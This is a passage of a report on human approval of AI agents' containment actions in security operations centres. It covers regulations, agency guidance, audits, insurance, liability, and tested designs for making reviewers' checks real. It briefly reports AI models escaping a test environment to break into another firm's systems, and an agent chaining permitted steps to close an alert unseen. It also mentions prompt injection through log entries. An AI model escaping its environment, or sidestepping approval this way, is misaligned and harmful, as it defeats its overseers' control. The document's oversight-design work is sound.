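| Who must comply | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Financial companies licensed by the state |
| Who answers | Management approves and oversees security measures, and can be held liable | Management has ultimate responsibility for technology risk | The top executive and the security chief sign a yearly statement on compliance |
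| First report to authorities | Within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and 24 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of determining that a reportable incident occurred |
| Containment | Requires measures for handling incidents, which include containing them | Requires firms to activate containment plans without delay | Requires a written response plan |

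None of the three requires a person to approve containment. DORA comes closest to endorsing containment without approval, because it names automated mechanisms for isolating affected systems among the techniques a firm may, but need not, use. It also requires firms to build network connections that they can cut instantly.

An 11-minute wait for approval would not threaten any of the reporting deadlines. DORA's duty to start containment plans without delay is harder to meet if a proposal made at 3 a.m. waits for approval until the office opens. A financial firm that requires approval therefore needs someone on call to give it.

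Pre-authorisation also fits quite well with management's responsibility. If the board approves a written policy that lets the agent isolate laptops but not servers, the organisation has a record of who accepted the risk. When night-shift analysts approve each action instead, it can tell only who was on duty.

Wrongful containment could become a reportable incident under NIS2. The directive's definition of an incident includes events that compromise the availability of data or services, even if no attacker is involved. If an agent mistakenly isolates a hospital's booking system and causes severe disruption, the hospital may have to report it.

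### Official guidance on approval

The most direct call for approval is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its US, UK, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts. It recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before agents carry them out. Its examples of actions where mistakes have serious consequences include resetting systems and deleting critical records. It says requests to delete logs should also wait for a person's approval.

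The examples don't include suspending an account or isolating a computer. Instead, the agencies tell organisations to classify actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Under that test, a company could reasonably require approval to isolate a payment server but not a laptop. But the agencies also say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Any autonomous containment is hard to fit under that description, and so is even an agent that reads employees' mail logs.

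The guidance also says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. A rule requiring approval for every server isolation clearly complies. A confidence threshold like Blackpoint's is a harder case, because the vendor sets the threshold but the agent produces the score that must meet it. The agencies recommend that agents stop and escalate to a person in uncertain situations, which also relies on the agent recognising its own uncertainty.

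The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agreement between agents may be a weak check. In one case, all three roles in Tsegai and colleagues' system accepted the same wrong dismissal.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied similar advice to cyber defence after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The agency said agents could become a powerful "force multiplier" for defenders, but it recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions and said organisations should be able to reverse what agents do. It would let agents act more independently as confidence in them grows.

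Australia asks less of its own government bodies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* accepts either a human in the loop or a human on the loop, and calls for processes that let people intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. A veto window could plausibly meet that standard in a government SOC, but it would not satisfy the joint guidance on high-impact actions.

Guidance for industrial sites is stricter. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from several countries, covers computers that run physical equipment such as generators. It advises operators to limit how far AI can actively control this equipment without a human in the loop, and says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" at these sites.

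CISA advises caution partly because a problem caused by AI can escalate before operators notice it. In office networks, however, vendors cite speed as a reason to remove the approver. CISA's advice is mainly about AI that helps run a plant, but a security agent could cause the same kind of problem by isolating the computer that controls a pump. A company with both offices and industrial sites therefore has good reason to set different permissions for each.

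NIST goes into more detail about defensive AI, but a company could cite its guidance to justify either requiring human approval or dropping it. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes AI that sorts incidents and recommends containment steps, with human review to ensure that the response is appropriate. It also lists "automated lock down" among AI's possible uses and suggests automated blocking or isolation to counter attacks that use AI.

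Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the draft also suggests defining the conditions for disabling AI's autonomy while responding to a risk. A SOC might normally let its agent isolate laptops without approval, but require approval once it suspects an intruder has tampered with the agent.

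The profile is voluntary and unfinished. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) records more than 1,400 comments on the draft, which the institute was still reviewing in the spring. In *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026), the consultancy KPMG suggests that regulators may come to use the profile as a benchmark for diligence. Even if they do, the current draft would not give them a clear rule on approval.

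### What a logged click proves

An auditor testing an approval step will usually sample actions and look for a record of each approval. In the accountant's case, the record might show that an analyst approved the suspension at 9:31 and that it took effect at 9:32. The auditor can confirm that the approval came first and that the analyst was authorised to give it. The record would pass this test even if the analyst had clicked after three seconds without opening a log.

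Suppose the auditor samples 25 suspensions and finds a valid approval for every one. The largest share of all suspensions that could plausibly lack an approval, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11%

That is useful evidence that the software enforces the approval step, but it doesn't show that anyone read any of the proposals.

The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, warned in a 2013 alert that a sign-off by itself is little or no evidence that a review was effective. The alert concerned controls over financial reporting, but the same reasoning applies to a security analyst's approval of an AI agent's action.

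The auditor could instead reinvestigate the 25 cases. In the earlier example where 20 of 34 containment proposals were mistaken, an analyst who accepted everything would have approved about 15 mistakes among the 25, and the auditor would probably notice. But if 98% of the agent's proposals were right, the auditor would have a 60% chance of finding no mistakes. The auditor therefore learns less about the analyst from this test when the agent is more accurate.

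An auditor would learn more from refusals than from approvals, since an analyst who refuses a proposal for a sound reason has probably looked at it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that reviewers prioritize cases in which a person denied an action.

Official advice on record-keeping focuses on the agent. Megas and colleagues call for preserving the AI's inputs, outputs and decision chains. CISA wants logs to identify the AI separately from any human user. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) describes a project to link agents' actions to an identity and to the user who delegated the work. Such records would help an investigator reconstruct why the agent proposed suspending the accountant, but they would not show which evidence the analyst opened before agreeing.

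Separate identities for agents are still important because automatic suspensions made through an analyst's account can look like the analyst's decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate also describes a scenario in which an attacker takes control of a purchasing agent and uses its excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs, which protects the record from tampering but does not make people more careful when they approve actions.

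### What insurance may cover

A company's statements to its insurer can matter as much as the policy's wording. In 2015, Columbia Casualty sued to avoid covering a data breach at Cottage Health, a California hospital group. The insurer relied partly on an exclusion for failing to maintain the security practices described in the application. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers said the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but had used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides then agreed to void the policy.

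Neither dispute involved an AI agent or approval of containment. But they show the risk of telling an insurer something that later stops being true, such as that analysts approve every isolation or that someone watches alerts around the clock. An administrator who relabels isolation as a non-sensitive action could unknowingly make an answer on an old insurance application false.

Some insurers also exclude losses involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Those policies mainly cover harm to other people and their property. A company worried about losing sales when its agent isolates a server would instead need to check its cyber policy, which may have its own AI exclusion.

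Cyber policies commonly cover income lost because of an attack, and some cover accidental system failures or a deliberate shutdown to stop an attack. If an agent isolates a server by mistake, the loss may not clearly fit any of these, because there was no attack and the software did what its settings allowed. Many policies also have a waiting period of several hours before cover for lost income begins. Suppose an agent wrongly isolates a payment server for eight hours, at a cost of $50,000 an hour. With an eight-hour waiting period, the company would bear the whole $400,000 even if the policy covered the mistake.

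### Who pays for a mistake or a delay

The company could try to recover its loss from the vendor, but software contracts often cap the vendor's liability. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability at single-digit millions of dollars. In 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta pursue most of its claims. The update was not an agent's decision, but the case shows that a customer's loss can far exceed what the vendor says it owes.

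New EU product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Individuals can claim compensation under them for harm such as injury, damage to personal property and loss of personal data, but a company could not use them to recover sales it lost when an agent isolated its server.

When an approver waits too long and the attack spreads, the company again bears the loss first. Its cyber policy may cover the attack even if an employee was slow, subject to the policy's conditions. If the approver works for an outside provider, the company may also have a contract claim, particularly if the provider promised to answer proposals within a set time. Under DORA, a financial firm remains fully responsible for its own compliance even when it outsources the service.

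Such a claim could still fail because the delay may not have caused the loss. In the earlier model with a 30-minute average breakout time, 54% of intruders had spread by the time an analyst approved a daytime suspension, but 33% would have spread even without the approval step. Waiting for approval therefore accounts for 21 of every 54 cases in which the intruder spread, or 39%. At night, it accounts for 49 of every 82, or 60%.

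Civil courts commonly ask whether a breach more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, the company would lose its claim over the daytime delay but win the one over the night-time delay. Logs showing when the intruder moved to the second system would be much better evidence than an average, so a company that depends on an outside approver should keep those logs itself.

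## Designs meant to make approval a real check

A record of approvals can satisfy an auditor even if nobody read the proposals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists many ways to help reviewers pay attention but doesn't test any of them. Other researchers have tested some of them, mostly on people who are not security analysts.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Kind of evidence | Main cost |
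|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer, weightier requests | Too many requests to read | Proposal | A bad rule affects every case it covers |
| Closed list of actions | The agent attempts something dangerous | Test on a working system, without analysts; a read-only version in a live SOC | The agent can still choose the wrong action from the list |
| Prompts that show the effect | The reviewer sees only the last step | Experiment with 80 volunteers | Longer reading; needs complete records |
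| Confidence signals adjusted to costs | The reviewer dismisses a risky case | Simulation | More false alarms |
| Judging before seeing the verdict | Deference to the agent | Experiments with trainee teachers and laypeople | Loses much of the agent's speed |
| Planted errors | Nobody knows how attentive reviewers are | Tested with 167 analysts as a measurement, not as a remedy | Reviewer time |
| Random audits of closures | Nobody reads wrong closures | Proposal; calculation below | Most wrong closures still escape |
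| Separate approver | The approver gains by approving quickly | Proposal | An extra person, who may know less about the case |

### Fewer and weightier requests

A company can authorise containment actions in advance if they do little harm and are easy to undo, such as isolating a laptop, so that analysts have more time to check more serious requests.

The drawback is that one careless rule can cause many wrongful actions. An analyst interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* described how SOCs already release playbooks only after at least two people have agreed to them. The same practice would suit pre-authorised actions, as would an expiry date for each permission.

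Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present it all for review. In the accountant's case, one request could cover suspending the account, resetting the password and deleting the forwarding rule. The approver would be interrupted once instead of three times, but would need to be able to refuse each action separately. Otherwise, approving a justified suspension could also mean approving an unnecessary password reset.

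### A closed list of permitted actions

A closed list limits what an agent can do even if the approver isn't paying attention. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built a system that works as follows:

1. The model reads an incident and picks one of six actions: block an address, end a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a custom script from a template on the central server.
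2. It names a target, such as the address to block.
3. Ordinary software checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format. It writes the command from a template, then checks the command for forbidden programs and suspicious characters.
4. Software on the affected machine runs the command.

The model never writes a command itself, so an attacker who hides instructions in a log entry cannot make it run arbitrary code. The system also limits how many actions it takes at once and how soon it can repeat one.

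The researchers tried the system on 54 alerts from three simulated attacks. The model proposed 41 actions, which all waited for manual approval, and the researchers carried out none of them. In a password-guessing attack, the model correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. In another attack, it was right to propose ending a process but named the wrong target, which the format check would have rejected.

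In the third attack, an intruder was using a valid account. The model should have disabled the account, but it proposed blocking the intruder's address four times instead. Koutidis and colleagues consider that the list of permitted actions kept this failure contained, because blocking an address is on the list. But the intruder could still have logged in to the account from another address.

The list also permits disabling users, so it would not prevent a mistaken suspension of the accountant. A format check can confirm that a target is a valid network address, but not that the address belongs to an intruder rather than to the company's own VPN. A company could add a second list of accounts and servers that the agent may never touch, but then the agent could not act if an intruder took one over.

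The read-only agent that Banstola and colleagues tested in a working SOC had a stricter list, and software checked the inputs to each call. The agent made an invalid call in two of the 108 tickets. A failed investigation wasted time but could not change any system. The study did not compare this agent with a less restricted one, so it doesn't show how much harm the list prevented.

### Prompts that show the effect in sequence

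An action can look harmless by itself but complete something the organisation has forbidden. Suppose an agent adds the São Paulo address to the company's list of VPN servers at 9:12. At 9:20 it asks to close the accountant's alert because the address is on that list. An approver who sees only the second request would probably accept it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval prompt designed for cases like this. It shows the user's original restrictions word for word, the exact action, and a single statement of what that action and the earlier steps would do together. The reviewer can open the records behind the statement. In the accountant's case, the prompt would show that the agent itself had added the address eight minutes earlier.

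The study tested the prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four prompts to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in tasks such as email and purchasing.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
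| Details, restrictions and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised around the effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Reorganising the same facts was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two prompts when the violation depended on several linked steps.

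The extra reading time is acceptable for important requests. The new prompt added about 17 seconds to each decision compared with the short description, or less than four minutes for 12 proposals.

A wrong statement of an action's effect could mislead the approver, so Hossain and colleagues use separate software, rather than the agent's own account, to record each step and trace where the data came from. In a test without people, the software detected 107 of 120 unsafe requests, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. When some records were missing, it detected only 51 of the 80 unsafe requests that depended on earlier steps, down from 69 with complete records.

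The same software can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests of one agent, this reduced the number of runs in which an unsafe action went ahead from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. These results suggest that software should block the violations it can detect from records, and that people should review only the cases it marks "unknown". The approval prompt in those cases would still not show who depends on the account or server.

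### Confidence signals adjusted to unequal costs

An agent that calls an alert benign with 85% confidence may sound reassuring, but it leaves a 15% chance of an attack. Whether that is low enough to close the alert depends on the cost of each mistake. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes showing the analyst a recommendation that takes those costs into account. If a missed attack costs M and a false alarm costs F, the analyst should investigate further when the chance of an attack is at least

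F / (F + M)

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so an alert with a 15% chance of being an attack should stay open. Containment can need a much higher threshold. It would be 67% for the payment server described earlier, where a mistaken isolation would cost $400,000 and a spreading attack would cost $200,000.

The paper reports a simulation using network records and two conventional classifiers, not language models. With one classifier, a threshold of 50% missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms. Adjusting the probabilities and lowering the threshold to 9% reduced the misses to 77 but increased the false alarms to 18,007.

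No people took part, and the simulated analyst always followed the threshold, so the simulation shows the benefit of a lower threshold, not of a better display. The paper also adds a safety rule that escalates alerts with a 45 to 55% chance of being attacks, even if they fall below the threshold. With a threshold of 9%, the rule never changes a decision because those alerts are already above it.

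Lowering the threshold would also help much less in a real queue. In the earlier example of 1,014 alerts, it could prevent at most 14 misses a day but could add hundreds of false alarms.

The agent's probabilities may be wrong, so a company has to compare many of them with known outcomes. Among alerts that the agent gives a 10% chance of being attacks, about one in ten should be real attacks. Attacks are rare, so collecting enough known cases could take a long time. An attacker who fools the agent may also get it to assign the attack a low probability.

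Banstola and colleagues found that analysts deleted the recommended action from 24 of the 40 drafts the agent marked uncertain, compared with 10 of the 30 it marked malicious. The uncertain cases may have been less serious, but analysts may also take "uncertain" as permission to close the ticket rather than a reason to investigate further.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

A reviewer who records a judgment before seeing the agent's verdict can compare the two. In Bono's trial, analysts who never saw the agent's verdicts missed far fewer of the attacks it had wrongly cleared than those shown the verdicts. But the trial did not test having analysts record their own answer before seeing the verdict.

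*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this effect with trainee teachers. Each read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing the AI's advice and gave a final answer afterward, while another saw the advice first. Half of the advice was wrong. The analysis covered 148 people in these two groups.

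When the advice was wrong, people who judged first ended up with the right plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. They copied the wrong advice in full 25.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the other group. When the advice was right, the two groups did about equally well (65.2% and 66.2%), though the study was too small to rule out a modest disadvantage from judging first.

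Agudo, Liberal and colleagues found a less lasting benefit in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). They asked 150 laypeople to judge defendants' guilt from witness statements. In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who had not yet seen its assessment judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. After the first group saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answers, only 43.2% were correct, not significantly more than the 34.2% in the other group.

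Across both groups, only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong answer, while 58 gave the correct answer and 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt. A security analyst might similarly change a correct verdict of "malicious" to "uncertain" after seeing that the agent disagreed. A SOC could guard against this by keeping the first judgment on record and sending disagreements to a second analyst, although neither experiment tested that arrangement.

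The main objection to blind review is that it gives up much of the time the agent saves. At the 2.4 minutes that Bono's control group spent on each harmless email, reading 400 closed emails would take 16 hours a day. Judging first is more practical for audits and the most consequential containment proposals. The agent could still collect the logs and hide only its verdict, which would save the analyst some searching, but the analyst would see only the evidence the agent retrieved.

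### Planted errors

A SOC can test how attentive its reviewers are by planting known mistakes among their real cases. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or get more training.

Bono's trial showed that plants can reveal over-reliance among professional analysts, but it did not test whether regular plants make analysts more careful. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* offers indirect support for that idea. In its experiment, 93% of people told about possible AI errors later reported noticing some, compared with 82% of those not told. But reporting that they noticed errors does not mean they corrected them, and these participants were doing an unrelated classification task.

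Planted proposals take reviewers' time away from real cases. If a full check takes 12 minutes, one planted containment proposal a day uses a tenth of a two-hour budget, while a planted closure that takes 2.4 minutes uses 2%. Either way, results build up slowly. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 plants in a month has a measured catch rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 94%. That interval is too wide for judging one analyst, so the team should pool its results.

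The software must also stop a planted proposal from taking effect, or an attention test could suspend a real employee. Mitchell and colleagues warn more generally that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people may work towards the measure instead of the goal. An analyst who expects planted proposals might reject anything unusual, which would raise the catch rate but delay containment of real attacks.

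### An approver who gains nothing from speed

An analyst whose bonus depends on clearing the queue has a reason to accept the agent's verdicts, as does a provider that earns more by handling more clients with the same staff. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer not benefit from the output's approval and that employers remove targets that discourage scrutiny.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. Separation may therefore reduce the bias, but this finding does not show how much it would help in a SOC. A security chief interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a model's mistake. A company should settle that question before it chooses an approver, because someone who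 expects another person to take the blame has less reason to check.

Full separation is hard for a small team to staff, and an outsider may not know that the accountant is travelling. An option that needs fewer people is to let the usual analysts approve urgent containment and have someone from another shift audit closures. The auditor would have no queue to clear, and the audit would not delay any response.

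### Two hours of reviewer time

Suppose that each day an agent closes 400 reported emails and proposes 12 containment actions, and the team has two hours for human review. Suppose also that 2% of the closures, or eight a day, are wrong, and that fully checking a proposal takes 12 minutes. Five of the proposals affect servers or important accounts. The other seven would isolate laptops, which the help desk can quickly reverse.

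Under the first scheme, a person must approve every proposal. Fully checking all 12 would take 144 minutes, so the reviewer checks ten and approves two unread. Under the second, the company pre-authorises the seven laptop isolations. The reviewer fully checks the five more serious proposals and examines one isolation afterwards. The remaining 48 minutes go to a random sample of 20 emails the agent closed, which the reviewer checks at 2.4 minutes each without seeing the agent's verdicts.

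| | Approve everything | Choose by consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Weighty proposals fully checked | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Laptop isolations fully checked | 5 of 7, beforehand | 1 of 7, afterwards |
| Closures read | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong closures found a day if 0.25% are wrong | 0 | 0.04 |
| If 2% are wrong | 0 | 0.33 |
| If 5% are wrong | 0 | 0.83 |

The expected number found is the sample size times the error rate times the share of errors that the reviewer recognises. Analysts in Bono's control group recognised 83% of the kinds of attack that the agent had wrongly cleared, so at a 2% error rate the calculation is

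20 × 0.02 × 0.83 ≈ 0.33

That is one wrong closure every three days. The 5% row matches the error rate of benign verdicts in Bono's trial.

Dropping advance checks on laptops also lets more mistaken isolations through. If 20% of proposals are wrong and reviewers refuse 46% of the wrong ones, as in Bono's trial, checking five isolations a day prevents about one mistaken isolation every two days. The second scheme allows those mistakes but finds a missed attack every three days. This is worthwhile if the help desk can reconnect a laptop within minutes and a missed attack could give an intruder access to someone's mailbox.

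Over 20 working days, the agent would make 160 wrong closures and the reviewer would find about seven. But if 5% of closures were wrong, the reviewer would find about 17, enough for the manager to notice that the agent was doing much worse than assumed.

Blind audits look less attractive once the team counts the time spent following up false flags. The table uses the false-flag rates from Bono's trial, 35% without the verdict and 14% with it.

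| In 48 minutes, with 2% of closures wrong | Verdict hidden | Verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Emails read | 20 | 27 |
| Wrong closures found | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harmless emails flagged | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| Wrong closures found if the 48 minutes must also cover a 12-minute check of each flag | 0.12 | 0.14 |

If each flag needs a full check within the same 48 minutes, reviewers find slightly fewer wrong closures with the verdict hidden than with it shown. Blind review is still better for estimating the agent's error rate. The team could shorten the follow-up by showing the agent's evidence after the reviewer records a judgment.

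The team could also choose some closures deliberately. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, dismissals for which the agent had retrieved no records were about 1.7 times as likely to be wrong as dismissals in general. If that held here, taking all 20 emails from such closures would raise the expected number of wrong closures found from 0.33 to about 0.56 a day, before follow-up. The team would still need to choose part of the sample at random to estimate the overall error rate.
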